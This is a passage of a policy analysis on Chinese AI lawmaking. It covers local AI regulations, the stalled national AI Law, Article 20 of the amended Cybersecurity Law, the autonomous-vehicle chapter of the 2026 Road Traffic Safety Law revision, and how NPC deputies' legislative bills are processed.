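| Generative AI | Jiangsu, Wuxi, Hangzhou | Providers must prevent illegal content, review output and prepare for emergencies |
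| Explanations | Jiangsu | In fields such as health care and finance, providers must explain decisions that may affect people's rights if those people ask |
| Fairness | Hangzhou | Algorithm providers must assess fairness and tell users about the algorithm's limits |
| Jobs | Nanjing, Hangzhou | Labour departments must respond to AI's effects on work, including by monitoring them |
| Government decisions | Hangzhou | Agencies must disclose the basic logic of algorithms that assist them and keep records |
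| Uncertain new products | Nanjing, Hangzhou | Companies may run trials within set limits |

The new drafts keep the two-level approach from Shenzhen and Shanghai. High-risk applications need a risk-warning system and an assessment before use. For medium- and low-risk applications, companies disclose information beforehand and regulators step in afterwards if necessary. Dong Yulan, who heads the AI development division at Hangzhou's development and reform commission, told 瞭望 that risk levels should depend on how a system is used and should change over time.

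Hangzhou's draft is the most adventurous. It would bar employers from using AI as an excuse for malicious layoffs or for avoiding their duties to workers, and it has a separate chapter on open-source AI. Hangzhou and Guangdong also have provisions on the "token economy", in which companies measure and sell AI services by the token, a small unit of text or other data. Wen Yuheng, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, sees this as a shift from helping people apply a technology to building a new kind of economy.

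National drafters can learn from local drafts which provisions officials and companies will accept. They can't yet learn much about whether the provisions work, because most have not taken effect. Shenzhen's 2022 regulation is one exception. The city's congress inspected how officials were carrying it out and found that they published lists of possible AI uses more readily than they put those uses into practice. The city took up the inspectors' recommendations in its later AI policies. National drafters could learn from the inspection that officials can easily meet a duty to publish lists without achieving much.

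Cities also can't test answers to some of the most important questions, because a local regulation applies only in its own area and an AI service usually operates in every province at once. The people 瞭望 interviewed wanted national legislation to settle who is responsible for harm, who owns training data and what AI's legal status is. They recommended that the law first state that AI is not a legal person and that people bear the responsibility, then divide that responsibility among providers, deployers and users.

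### Better coordination

In a May 2025 commentary translated by Geopolitechs, Zhang Linghan argued that the title was dropped because the government wanted a better-organised body of law, and that the law remained as important and urgent as before. She wrote that the State Council and the NPC Standing Committee had aligned their wording, as the Legislation Law encourages, and that the broader phrase left room for laws on data and particular industries as well as a general AI law.

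She also showed that titles often appear in some plans but not others. The Stamp Tax Law and the revision of the Company Law were not in every annual plan, but both passed. The government added the regulation on protecting minors online to its plans and removed it several times before adopting it. Other laws passed under a different name from the one in the plan.

The 2026 plan supports Zhang on one point, because the State Council asked for both a comprehensive law and more specific legislation. But coordination does not really explain why the title was dropped, because both bodies could have listed an "AI Law" and added a sentence about related laws. Her examples show that a dropped bill can survive, but they do not explain why this one was dropped. Zhang also co-wrote the March 2024 scholars' draft, so she has some reason to be hopeful about the law's prospects.

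### Rules for particular uses first

Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues in Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) that China should make rules for specific problems first and write a single AI law when conditions are ripe. AI in a hospital raises different problems from AI in a car, and a law covering both might contain little except general principles. Before writing the national law, lawmakers can learn from court cases and local regulations.

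Zhi sets three conditions for that law. Lawmakers must understand how AI develops, how industries use it, and how existing rules and regulators are working. The conditions are sensible, but he does not say how to tell when they have been met. The first is especially difficult because AI keeps changing, so lawmakers who waited for a settled understanding of it could wait indefinitely.

China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) is an English version of the interview that leaves out the three conditions and combines Zhi's answers with those of Dai Xin, a law professor at Peking University. In this version, Zhi wants to raise rules on algorithm registration and security assessment above the level of "administrative regulations". In Chinese he refers to departmental rules, which rank lower, so a State Council regulation would satisfy what he says there without a vote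 in the legislature.

The sector-first explanation fits what the government has done. Ministries have regulated recommendation algorithms, generated media, chatbots and AI companions one after another, and in 2025 the legislature added an AI article to the Cybersecurity Law. Wang Hongyu, an official at the legislature, had described this approach in a public speech in July 2024, before the title disappeared. Wang recommended using existing law where possible, letting the State Council or local governments legislate for particular uses, and fixing urgent problems through small laws or amendments. A general AI law would deal with the problems these areas share.

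Wang's speech makes this explanation more credible than one offered only after the plan had changed. But the explanation has become weaker since May 2026, when the State Council asked for faster work on a comprehensive law. Either the government now thinks it has learned enough, or the separate rules have left gaps it now wants to close.

### Growth before regulation

According to Geopolitechs, Wang also told the 2024 China Internet Rule of Law Conference that an excessive pursuit of safety could hold back the technology and make China lose its competitive advantage. He said that failing to develop was the greatest form of *bu anquan* (lack of safety or security). By this argument, a law that slowed the AI industry down would make the country less safe.

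Wang cited Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone to walk ahead of a motor vehicle on the road, as a warning about what early regulation can do to an industry. The Geopolitechs newsletter concluded that China would not enact an AI law for at least two to three years, and its forecast has held so far.

Concern about growth probably explains much of the caution in 2024 and 2025, but it is a less convincing reason to have no law at all. A law can also help companies, for instance by clarifying which data they may use for training, and Zhi wants lawmakers to put innovation first and remove obstacles to AI development. The March 2024 scholars' draft shows what such a law might look like. The priority for growth may therefore be a better guide to what the law will contain than to when it will pass.

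### Rivalry between ministries

A general AI law would have to settle who is in charge, and some ministries might prefer to leave that open. Dai Xin told Legal Daily that the law should set out which bodies decide which questions, and by what procedures. The Cyberspace Administration currently runs the filing system, the industry ministry looks after the AI industry, and the NDRC coordinates "AI Plus", so each could gain or lose from a clear division of authority.

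Rory Truex, a political scientist at Princeton University, studied this kind of delay in *Authoritarian Gridlock?* (2020). He compared the legislature's plans with what it passed, mainly for the years when Hu Jintao led the Party. About 48 percent of laws did not pass within the planned period, and about 12 percent took more than ten years. Drawing also on case studies, especially of the 2009 Food Safety Law, he argued that bills can stall when groups inside the regime disagree, and that a sudden rise in public attention can get them moving again.

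By that standard, the AI Law is not especially late. It was first listed three and a half years ago, and only ever as a preparatory item, a weaker promise than the ones Truex measured. But his figures come mostly from before Xi Jinping took power, and Xi may be better able to force ministries to agree.

The evidence of rivalry between agencies over the AI Law is circumstantial. Many agencies are involved and no drafter has been named, but a project at an early stage might not have a named drafter anyway. The Financial Law is being drafted by four financial agencies that also have overlapping powers to protect. The State Council still named all four in its plans for 2025 and 2026, and the NPC Standing Committee put the bill on its 2026 list for a first reading. Involving several ministries therefore does not necessarily keep a law off the list, though it may slow the law down.

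The better-supported explanation for the delay up to 2025 is the preference for narrower rules first, along with the concern for growth, because Wang gave both reasons publicly at the time. Rivalry may matter more from now on, since officials can agree that they want a comprehensive law long before they agree on who should enforce it. If Truex is right about public attention, a serious AI accident or scandal could push them to settle that disagreement faster than another year of research would.

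## The AI article added to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025

The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, is China's basic law on network security. The NPC Standing Committee amended it for the first time on 28 October 2025 and added an article on AI, now Article 20. According to Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025), the bill contained nothing on AI at its first reading in September. The article was therefore added during the seven weeks the legislature was handling the bill, and the official record gives some idea of when and at whose request.

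### A bill about fines

The Cyberspace Administration published a first version of the amendment in September 2022. Han Kun Law Offices lists the agency under its state name, while NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025) lists it under its Party name. That version would have raised the maximum fine for breaches of network security duties to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover, to match the Personal Information Protection Law. It would also have let regulators bar the people responsible from holding certain jobs.

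The agency published a second version on 28 March 2025 and took comments for a month. Mayer Brown's *China Proposes Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law* (2025) reports that this version again proposed higher penalties, meant to fit with the two newer data laws. The bill that reached the legislature in September mirrored the March version, according to MLex's *China's top legislature issues draft cybersecurity law amendment for public comment* (2025).

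The adopted law caps fines for breaches of network security duties at 10 million yuan, a fifth of the fixed amount proposed in 2022, and drops the proposed link to turnover. This change saved companies more money than any other. The agency probably made it before the bill reached the NPC Standing Committee for its first reading, because the September bill closely followed the March version.

NPC Observer names the Cyberspace Administration and the NPC Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission as the main drafters. The Council of Chairpersons, which sets the committee's agenda, submitted the bill. The legislature's staff had therefore helped write the text its members would review, which makes it harder to treat the regulator and the legislature as opposing sides.

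At the first reading on 8 September, the bill was still about penalties, especially for large data breaches and damage to critical information infrastructure such as energy or transport systems, China Daily's *High penalties suggested for data breaches* (2025) reported. The public could comment from 12 September to 11 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National People's Congress opened public consultation on Cybersecurity Law (Draft Amendment)*. Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025) reported that the legislature received 162 comments.

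### Who asked for the AI article

Wang Xiang, spokesman for the Legislative Affairs Commission, announced the AI provision on 23 October, the day before the second reading. He said that AI and other new technologies had created new cybersecurity challenges and that cybercrime was frequent, according to China Daily's *Nation to update cyber law to strengthen AI oversight* (2025).

The NPC's Constitution and Law Committee, which revises bills between readings, gave a fuller account in its 24 October report, available in English in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025). The committee listed four main groups of changes and the kinds of people who had asked for each.

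| Subject | Who asked, according to the committee | What the committee proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles | Some Standing Committee members | A new article on Party leadership and building a "cyber power" |
| AI | Some Standing Committee members, local authorities and members of the public | A new article on AI development and risk |
| Personal information | Some Standing Committee members | A sentence requiring network operators to follow the Civil Code and other laws |
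| Penalties | Some Standing Committee members, government departments and members of the public | Higher fines for selling uncertified equipment, and other changes |

The committee did not say which members asked for the AI article or how many did. It mentioned government departments in connection with penalties but not AI, so if its list is complete, no ministry asked for the article.

The Cyberspace Administration still had a chance to influence the text, because its officials attended the committee's meeting on 28 September, when members went through the bill article by article. The public could comment until 11 October, and the committee met again on 15 October. Comments sent after the September meeting could therefore have affected the text only at the October meeting or later.

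In its very short explanation, the committee wrote that it had studied the request and recommended a new provision, and then set out the wording. It did not give its reasons or mention any objections. The committee has used this kind of language for years. DigiChina's *The Situation of the Revision of the Cybersecurity Law (Draft)* (2016) records that in June 2016, when the committee explained the changes in the second draft of the original Cybersecurity Law, it also attributed some of them to "some Standing Committee members". The phrase is a convention, and it would probably be the same whether a member had thought of the idea alone or a Party official had suggested it.

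One member, Hao Ping, publicly called for forward-looking assessments and continuous monitoring of AI, and for transparency and accountability in its use, according to Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law, highlighting safe AI development* (2025). The law's AI article covers monitoring and assessment but does not mention transparency or accountability. Xinhua does not date his remarks, so he may have made them after the committee had written the provision.

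### From the committee's wording to the final article

The wording changed again between the committee's report and the vote four days later. The table compares Wang's 23 October summary in Chinese, from a CCTV report carried by Huanqiu, with the final text in People's Daily's *新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* (2026). On these points, the summary matches the English version of the committee's report.

| Subject | Committee's version | Adopted Article 20 |
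|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 安全风险监测评估: monitoring and assessment of *anquan* (safety or security) risks | 风险监测评估: monitoring and assessment of risks |
| Supervision | 创新并加强人工智能安全监管: "innovate and strengthen" *anquan* supervision of AI | 加强……安全监管: "strengthen" *anquan* supervision |
| Aim | 促进人工智能健康发展: promote AI's healthy development | 促进人工智能应用和健康发展: promote AI's application and healthy development |

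The word "application" matters most, because it brings the article closer to the State Council's "AI Plus" policy, which is mainly about getting people to use AI. Removing *anquan* from the phrase on monitoring slightly widens it, so officials could now read it to cover, for example, the risk that AI puts people out of work, which they would not normally call a matter of *anquan*.

The adopted article also has a second paragraph, on using AI and other new technologies to improve cybersecurity. The Japanese translation by CISTEC (2025), a Japanese organisation that advises on trade controls, shows that the 2016 law already supported the use of "new network technologies" for the same purpose. The drafters moved that sentence to Article 20, reworded it and added AI. The provision quoted in the committee's report does not include this second paragraph.

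NPC Observer lists another committee report, on suggested revisions, dated 27 October, so the last edits to the AI wording probably came from the Standing Committee's discussions that week. The edits are small, but they mean that members could still change the article after Wang had announced it to the press.

Geopolitechs' introduction presents the committee's wording as the text of the amended law, although its full translation further down has the final wording. Translators also disagree about *anquan* here, with Geopolitechs using "safety supervision" and CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) using "security supervision".

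### What the article requires, and of whom

Article 20 commits the state to supporting basic AI research and work on key technologies such as algorithms. It also commits the state to building up training data and computing power, improving ethical norms, strengthening risk monitoring and supervision, and promoting the use of AI. The article does not name an agency or set a deadline.

Article 20 does not give companies any duties either, so an inspector cannot check whether a company has obeyed it. Article 23, by contrast, requires network operators to appoint someone responsible for cybersecurity and to keep certain logs for at least six months, and an inspector can check whether they have kept those logs.

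Wang called the AI article a "provision of principle". *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, similarly found no implementation mechanism in the article, but expected more specific regulations or technical standards to follow.

None of the law's penalty clauses refers to Article 20. The clauses that the legislature added or rewrote in 2025 cite other articles, such as those on network protection, certified equipment and banned content. The remaining clauses date from 2016, when the law had no AI article.

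The new fines are a bigger risk for AI companies. The law counts companies that provide services online as network operators, which normally includes a company with a public chatbot. If such a company neglects its security duties and its users' data leaks on a large scale, regulators can now fine it between 500,000 and 2 million yuan. The previous maximum for an ordinary network operator was 100,000 yuan, according to the Library of Congress's *China* (2026).

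The committee also made one penalty harder to avoid. Under the September bill, regulators "may" suspend a business, close its website or app, or revoke its licence for the most serious failures to stop banned information. The committee recommended deleting "may", and the adopted clause, in CISTEC's translation, requires regulators to order one of these measures. This change could cost a company far more than anything in Article 20, but it received much less attention.

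Article 20 could be more useful to regulators, who need a higher-level legal basis for any new duties they impose. Zhang Yanlai, director of Zhejiang Kenting Law Firm, told Caixin that it provides a legal foundation for future rules on AI safety. For example, the Cyberspace Administration might cite it to defend a rule requiring developers to report dangerous faults, since the legislature has now told the state to strengthen risk monitoring.

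But the article gives that task to the state and does not mention reporting by companies. A company's lawyers could reasonably argue that such a general sentence can't support an expensive new duty. Regulators may not need the article, because they cited the Cybersecurity Law as a basis for the 2023 generative AI measures before the law mentioned AI.

### References to the article since January 2026

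The amended law took effect on 1 January 2026. That month People's Daily quoted the first paragraph of Article 20 and an official from the Cyberspace Administration's legal bureau, who said the amendment set out both safety provisions and measures to support AI. Zhao Peng, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, told the newspaper that the change reflected a policy of supporting innovation while helping the technology fit smoothly into society and protecting people's legal rights.

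The newspaper also described a recent case against a Beijing company. Its app collected information about which other apps people installed and removed, even when the company's app was not in use. When users uploaded pictures to make AI avatars, the app asked for storage access it did not need. Regulators warned and fined the company under the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The case involved an AI feature, but the offence was collecting too much data, which regulators could punish without an AI article.

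English summaries have focused on the article's support for AI. The Library of Congress mentioned research, computing power and the use of AI in cyber defence, but left out ethics, risk monitoring and supervision. CSET's introduction to its April 2026 translation also says the new language is about state support, including support for making AI programs more secure.

Future use of Article 20 will be hard to trace. It cannot be the basis for a fine, so it is most likely to appear where a ministry states the legal grounds for a new rule. The 2023 generative AI measures cited whole statutes in that section, without article numbers. If ministries keep doing this, the citation will not show whether a rule is based on Article 20 or on another part of the Cybersecurity Law.

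Caixin interpreted the amendment as part of a shift away from a single AI law and towards rules for particular sectors. That was a fair reading in October 2025, but the State Council has since called for faster work on comprehensive AI legislation. The AI article was much easier to pass than a general law would be, because nobody had to decide which ministry should be in charge.

### The article on Party leadership

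The new Article 3 went through the same process as the AI article. It requires cybersecurity work to follow the Party's leadership and a "holistic" view of national security, to balance development with security, and to help build China into a cyber power. The committee said the article came from Standing Committee members who wanted the law to include Xi Jinping's thinking on the subject. Its wording did not change between the committee's report and the final law, whereas the AI article's did.

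An article on Party leadership is unlikely to have depended on a few members happening to suggest it. *Cyber power* is one of Xi's slogans, and the Central Committee repeated it in the communiqué of its October 2025 meeting. Members may well have proposed the article, but they would have known that the leadership wanted it, or at least that no one could safely oppose it.

This makes the committee's account of the AI article weaker evidence that legislators acted on their own. The committee described both requests in the same way. If "some Standing Committee members suggested" can describe an idea that came from the top of the Party, that phrase alone can't show that the AI article came from elsewhere.

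### Whether the legislature has influence of its own

The bill gained an AI article and an article on Party leadership after its first reading, some penalties became stricter, and the AI wording changed again in the final days. The simplest version of the "rubber stamp" view, that the legislature receives finished texts and approves them, is therefore wrong in this case. By comparison, the Five-Year Plan's passage on AI regulation went through the full NPC session in March 2026 unchanged.

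Perhaps legislators change only what the Party wants or allows them to change, and the record of the amendment fits this view quite well. The committee wrote that the amendment was needed to carry out the Central Committee's decisions. Wang linked the AI article to Xi's directives, including one to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair" direction, according to China Policy's *rationale behind Cybersecurity Law revision*.

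The dates also suggest a link between the AI article and the Party's recommendations for the Five-Year Plan. The Central Committee adopted the recommendations on 23 October, the day Wang announced the article, and the Party published them on 28 October, the day the amendment passed. They called for work on basic theory, computing power, algorithms and data, and for better AI laws and ethical codes. Article 20 covers nearly all of this.

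But the Constitution and Law Committee's last recorded meeting before the report was on 15 October, five days before the Central Committee met. The committee may have seen a draft of the recommendations, or it could have taken the same ideas from the "AI Plus" opinions of August or Xi's speech in April, both public. The similarity shows that the article agreed with Party policy, but not that anyone in the Party ordered it.

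The Cyberspace Administration left AI out of its March 2025 version, which is some evidence that it did not plan the article. However, Xi called for faster work on AI laws in a speech on 25 April, two days before comments on that version closed. The agency may have decided after the speech that it wanted an AI provision and then waited for the legislature to add one. That seems roundabout, since the agency was one of the bill's main drafters and had more than four months before the first reading.

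Rory Truex's work on delayed laws suggests another view of the legislature, as a place where parts of the state bargain with each other. This could explain why local authorities and the public are listed alongside Standing Committee members as having asked for an AI article. The legislature's staff had sent the bill to provincial congresses, central departments, some NPC deputies and research institutions. An official in a province that wanted more computing centres would have had reason to ask for state support for them. The committee did not publish the replies, so it is impossible to tell whether anyone did.

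The committee was more open about the limits on its choices in June 2026, when it reported on a draft law that would let prosecutors bring lawsuits in the public interest. Some people wanted the law to cover more kinds of case and others wanted fewer. The committee answered in *关于《中华人民共和国检察公益诉讼法（草案）》修改情况的说明* (2026) that the scope should follow the Party centre's decisions, as well as the prosecutors' constitutional role and practical needs. It then recommended several changes, including letting prosecutors bring cases against government agencies over the rights of older and disabled people.

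The AI article is probably another example of the legislature using its limited freedom. The Party had made AI governance a priority, but there is no sign that it had required the Cybersecurity Law to include an article on AI, or the article to mention training data. The NPC Standing Committee and its staff may well have decided those things. It is unknown what the leadership approved in private before 23 October, or whether anyone had encouraged the members who asked for the article.

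The case is also a fairly easy test of the legislature's influence, because the AI article took no power from any ministry and imposed no cost on any company, so hardly anyone had a reason to fight it. The vote doesn't provide evidence of that influence either, because NPC Observer gives no count for the amendment. For the original law in 2016, it records 154 votes in favour, none against and one abstention.

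## Self-driving cars in the 2026 revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law

On 25 August 2026 the NPC Standing Committee held its first reading of a revised Road Traffic Safety Law. The bill has a nine-article chapter on autonomous vehicles, which would make carmakers responsible for traffic violations that happen while their cars are driving themselves. Unlike the AI article in the Cybersecurity Law, which gave companies no duties, the chapter would give them several. The Ministry of Public Security drafted the bill, and the State Council submitted it to the legislature. This is a more usual route than that of the cybersecurity amendment, which the Council of Chairpersons submitted.

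### Road tests and the 2021 draft

The legislature passed the current law in 2003 and amended it in 2007, 2011 and 2021. The amended text, as posted by the Pingdingshan city government, has no chapter on autonomous vehicles. Companies have tested self-driving cars under lower-ranking rules. The industry, public security and transport ministries issued joint road-test rules in 2018 and replaced them in 2021.

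Cities added their own rules. Under Beijing's trial rules for road tests, the city's transport commission leads a joint group with the traffic police and the economy and information technology bureau. Outside experts assess each application, and a third-party body monitors the tests. Beijing's 2024 draft regulation on autonomous vehicles restricts them to areas and roads the city chooses. Neither the cities nor the ministries could change the national law's assumption that a car has a human driver.

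State Council agencies asked for public comments on a full revision of the law in 2015 and 2021, according to NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026). The 2021 draft (gov.cn, 2021) had one article on self-driving cars, near the end. The 2026 bill differs a lot from that draft.

| Subject | Draft of 2021 | Bill of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Person in the driver's seat | Must watch the road and be ready to take over | No such duty in the chapter |
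| Traffic violations | Officials determine the responsibility of the driver and the system's developer | The manufacturer or importer answers if the system was active |
| Driving data | The car must record it in real time | The manufacturer must give it to the police when they need it |
| Cars without manual controls | Left to other rules | Same chapter, except for special-purpose vehicles such as delivery robots |

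The most important change, from shared responsibility to manufacturer responsibility, therefore came before the legislature received the bill. The two texts do not show who made it. It could have been the Ministry of Public Security itself, the Ministry of Justice when it reviewed the draft, or another ministry the drafters consulted.

### From the ministry to the first reading

In March 2026 Zhao Leji promised deputies that the NPC Standing Committee would revise the traffic law that year (MLex, *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions for 2026*, 2026). The State Council also included the bill in its May plan. On 18 August the Council of Chairpersons set the dates of the session and proposed an agenda of ten bills, including this one.

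Justice Minister He Rong, whose ministry coordinates government bills, presented the bill on behalf of the State Council, according to China Youth Daily's *为自动驾驶划定安全红线* (2026). Members discussed it in groups on 28 August. The legislature published it the same day and gave the public 30 days to comment, Yangtse Evening Post (2026) reported.

The bill had probably received only one reading by early December 2026, because news coverage since October does not mention a second. NPC Observer expects it to pass after three readings. At the usual pace, it would pass around the middle of 2027.

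### What the chapter requires

China sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the car can steer and brake, but the driver has to supervise it. At Level 3 the system does all the driving in certain conditions, and a person must take over when prompted. At Level 4 the system can drive in those conditions without a person ready to take over.

Article 95 of the bill does not use level numbers. It defines an autonomous vehicle as one that performs "all dynamic driving tasks" in place of the driver, within the conditions it was designed for (Newly Possible's English translation, *Draft Revision*). Driver assistance performs only some of those tasks. A car with driver assistance counts as an ordinary car, and so does an autonomous car whose system is switched off. The definition therefore does not affect most drivers. In 2026, 70.5 percent of passenger cars had Level 2 features,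 according to China News Service's *中国拟为自动驾驶划出“法治跑道”* (2026), while the first Level 3 models were only starting to use roads in certain areas.

A manufacturer that wants a permit to produce an autonomous model must first have a qualified body test whether the model obeys traffic rules. The owner then registers the car and may switch on the autonomous system in the conditions it was designed for. The manufacturer must prevent it from being switched on in any others. Anyone who changes the system without permission risks a fine, and the police can have the car scrapped if its owner cannot restore it.

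After a crash, the police may retrieve the car's data and have specialists examine it, and the manufacturer must cooperate. Manufacturers must also supply data for registration, traffic management and investigations of violations. But the chapter does not specify which data a car must record or how long the manufacturer must keep it. It also imposes no general duty to report crashes or software faults, so the police will mostly have to request this information.

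The Ministry of Public Security would assess the risks of self-driving systems together with the departments for vehicle products and transport. If a system is unsafe, officials can order the manufacturer to suspend it and to recall or repair the cars.

Manufacturers must also train owners and honestly describe the conditions in which the system works. Legislators were responding to some carmakers' practice of selling driver assistance as "autonomous driving". However, the article covers manufacturers of autonomous vehicles, so a company that sells only driver assistance might argue that it is exempt. The bill's chapter on penalties also sets no fine for misleading advertising or withholding data, which leaves punishment to other laws.

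Outside the chapter, the bill would bar internet platforms from using algorithms to force or encourage their workers to break traffic rules, according to Legal Daily's *道路交通安全法修订草案提请审议* (2026). This would address in national law part of the concern about delivery riders that influenced the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms.

### One crash under the current law and the bill

Suppose a Level 3 car is driving itself on an approved city road while the man in the driver's seat reads his messages. The car runs a red light and breaks the leg of a pedestrian who has the right of way.

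Under the current law, the police would normally treat him as the driver. He would be penalized for the red light, and the accident report would probably put the fault on him. The compulsory insurance would pay the pedestrian up to its limit. The "motor vehicle side" would owe the rest, which in practice means him, the car's owner or their commercial insurer. If he blamed the software, he would have to bring a defect claim against the carmaker, which would have most of the evidence.

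Under the bill, if a self-driving car ran a red light, the police would first find out whether the self-driving system was active. If it was, the manufacturer would be held responsible for the violation unless it could prove that the system had nothing to do with it, for example because the driver had pressed the accelerator.

The manufacturer's penalty is less clear. The bill's ordinary fine for breaking traffic rules is 50 to 200 yuan, or up to 500 yuan (about 70 dollars) in serious cases, but that article covers drivers, owners and managers of vehicles and does not mention manufacturers. Penalties against a driving licence can't apply to manufacturers either. The Ministry of Public Security would have to settle this in its detailed rules. A 500 yuan fine would be trivial for a carmaker, but an order to suspend the system could be very expensive, since every car with the same software might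 have the same fault.

The pedestrian's claim would change much less. The bill keeps the current compensation formula and does not specify whether the "motor vehicle side" is the owner or the manufacturer when the system was driving. Autonomous cars would need compulsory insurance too, but the State Council still has to write the rules for it.

The result could be very different if the system had handed control back two seconds before the junction. The system would have been inactive when the car ran the light, so the bill would treat the car as an ordinary one and the man as its driver, even though he barely had time to look up.

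### Objections to the draft

Zheng Fei, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, advised the government on the chapter. In Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law*, he raised the handover problem and warned that a carmaker could deactivate the system or tamper with it after an accident to avoid liability. He wanted clearer rules on storing and protecting data. He thinks the provisions do not fully cover compensation, product liability or criminal liability. If the pedestrian had died, prosecutors would have no guidance from the chapter on whether to charge the man in the seat, an engineer or nobody. Because Zheng advised on the text, the drafters probably knew about at least some of these gaps.

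Wang Tiemin, a member of the NPC Standing Committee, wanted the law to divide responsibility by level of automation. This would help with the handover of control from the car to the driver, because a person in a Level 3 car has to respond when the system asks them to take over and a passenger in a Level 4 car does not. The Constitution and Law Committee could respond to his proposal in its report at the second reading.

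Zheng Zhifeng, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, defended the basic rule in China Youth Daily. He argued that looking for a driver's fault makes little sense when the system is driving, and that buyers will worry less if they know they won't be blamed. Another member of the committee, Xu Hui, welcomed the move away from a safety system built around the driver.

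Carmakers have reason to object to the bill. China News Service reported that companies had advertised driver assistance as self-driving and then, after accidents, blamed users for not taking over in time. The bill would make that defence harder for a true autonomous system, because the company would have to prove that its software was not involved. Some commentators think carmakers would need to monitor their cars in real time and remain responsible for safety throughout each car's life. The chapter does not explicitly impose either duty, though a company would want the monitoring data to prove its case. Carmakers could send comments to the legislature until late September, but it does not normally publish them individually.

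### Why this bill could move before the AI Law

The drafters could define the product they were regulating. Officials can test whether a self-driving car stops at a red light, and the car's data should show whether the system was driving. A general AI law has no single product to define, which supports the argument for making rules for particular uses first, at least where the use is as distinct as driving.

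Regulators were also already in place. The police register cars, investigate crashes and punish violations, and the industry ministry approves models for production. The bill adds self-driving systems to this work. One article requires the Ministry of Public Security to write the detailed rules with other departments. The ministries can still disagree over those rules, but nobody has to create a new AI regulator or decide which ministry should lead. The same article gives the ministry a clear legal basis for new duties, which the Cybersecurity Law's AI article does not provide.

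People also understand the harm a car can do when it hits someone, and China has had compulsory insurance and compensation rules for years. Legislators can disagree about who should pay without first agreeing that there is a danger.

Carmakers also stand to gain from the bill, which would help remove legal barriers to selling cars at Level 3 and above, according to MLex's *China proposes road-safety framework for autonomous vehicles in law revamp* (2026). The robotaxi service Apollo Go had already given more than 17 million rides across 22 cities worldwide, according to a research institute's report covered by Huanqiu. For a company that wants to expand across China, national duties may well be better than a different set of permissions in every city.

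In April, the industry ministry consulted on a mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, under which drivers must stay engaged, according to Xinhua's *China seeks public opinion on national standard for L2 driver assistance systems* (2026). On 4 August, three weeks before the legislature's first reading of the revision, the ministry introduced the first mandatory safety standard for Levels 3 and 4. The standard requires safety systems before companies deploy the technology, according to Cheng's *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Caixin's *Business Brief (Aug. 5)* (2026) reports that from July 2027 a system must be at least as safe as a qualified human driver. The ministry could set that technical requirement itself, but it needed the legislature to change who is responsible when a self-driving car runs a red light.

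The revision was slow. The government first asked for comments in 2015. Most of the bill's 170 articles don't concern self-driving cars and cover subjects such as drunk driving, electric bicycles and abandoned cars. The rules on self-driving cars advanced partly because the traffic law needed a general revision anyway, whereas an AI Law would have to get onto the agenda by itself.

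## What CPPCC members and NPC deputies can change

In March 2023, NPC deputies submitted four bills asking for a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law. Seven months later, an NPC committee replied that the revision was already on the legislature's agenda, according to the National People's Congress' *2023 Special Committee Year end Reports* (2024). The revision had its first reading in August 2026. Work on it had begun before the deputies submitted their bills, since State Council agencies had asked for public comments on a full revision as early as 2015.

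Deputies and CPPCC members make thousands of requests like this every year, and in 2026 many were about AI. Deputies' requests for new laws go to committees of the legislature, while CPPCC members' proposals go to ministries and Party bodies.

### From thirty signatures to a year-end report

A deputy can ask for a new law in two ways. A "suggestion" (建议) needs only one signature and usually goes to a government agency. A "bill" (议案) is a request for the legislature to act, and it needs the support of 30 deputies or one of the NPC's 35 delegations. Deputies submitted 226 bills and more than 7,000 suggestions at the March 2026 session, according to Xinhua's *Lawmakers submit 226 proposals to annual legislative session* (2026).

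The National People's Congress's rules of procedure (2021) let the Presidium, which runs each session, decide whether a bill goes on the agenda. The Presidium follows the advice of a secretariat, which almost always finds that none needs to be added. NPC Observer's *What Happens to the Delegate Bills Introduced During Annual NPC Sessions?* (2024) found one exception in 45 years, a 1993 bill from the Guangdong delegation on preparing for Hong Kong's return to China.

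One reason is that officials plan the session in detail beforehand. A former official of the NPC Standing Committee wrote that new bills could bring in "uncertain and uncontrollable factors". Another is that many of the bills aren't ready. Deputies do not have to include a draft law, and only about half did in 2021. The others explained the problem and what a law should do about it.

The bills therefore go to the NPC's ten special committees. Over the next four to six months, a committee asks the relevant ministries, courts or Party bodies for their views and contacts the deputies who signed. The committee that handled the traffic bills did this by phone, WeChat, visits and meetings. On 18 September 2023 it reviewed its 37 bills and found that 32 asked for laws already on the legislature's plans. The committee had recommended projects from the bills for the five-year plan, which was published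 eleven days before the review, so deputies may have had some influence on that plan.

Each committee reports to the NPC Standing Committee in October or December. If a law is already on a plan, the committee usually urges the drafters to study the bill and work faster. If the law is not on a plan but the committee likes the idea, it may recommend adding the law "when the conditions are ripe". If the committee does not like the idea, it may point to existing rules, suggest a lower-ranking rule first or call for better enforcement.

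The committees often agree with the ministries they consult. When deputies asked for a law on chips in 2024, the planning commission (NDRC) said that the need for one required more study, and the committee agreed (Changhao, 2025, *February 2025*). In 2025 the Yunnan delegation wanted a law on data leaving the country, but the National Data Administration preferred to carry out existing policies, and the committee again agreed (Changhao, 2026, *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*).

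A committee has more freedom to act when the ministries disagree. The agriculture and finance ministries wanted a law on farm insurance in 2025, but the financial regulator thought it was too early. The committee sided with the two ministries and promised to push for legislation.

### Fewer bills, checked earlier

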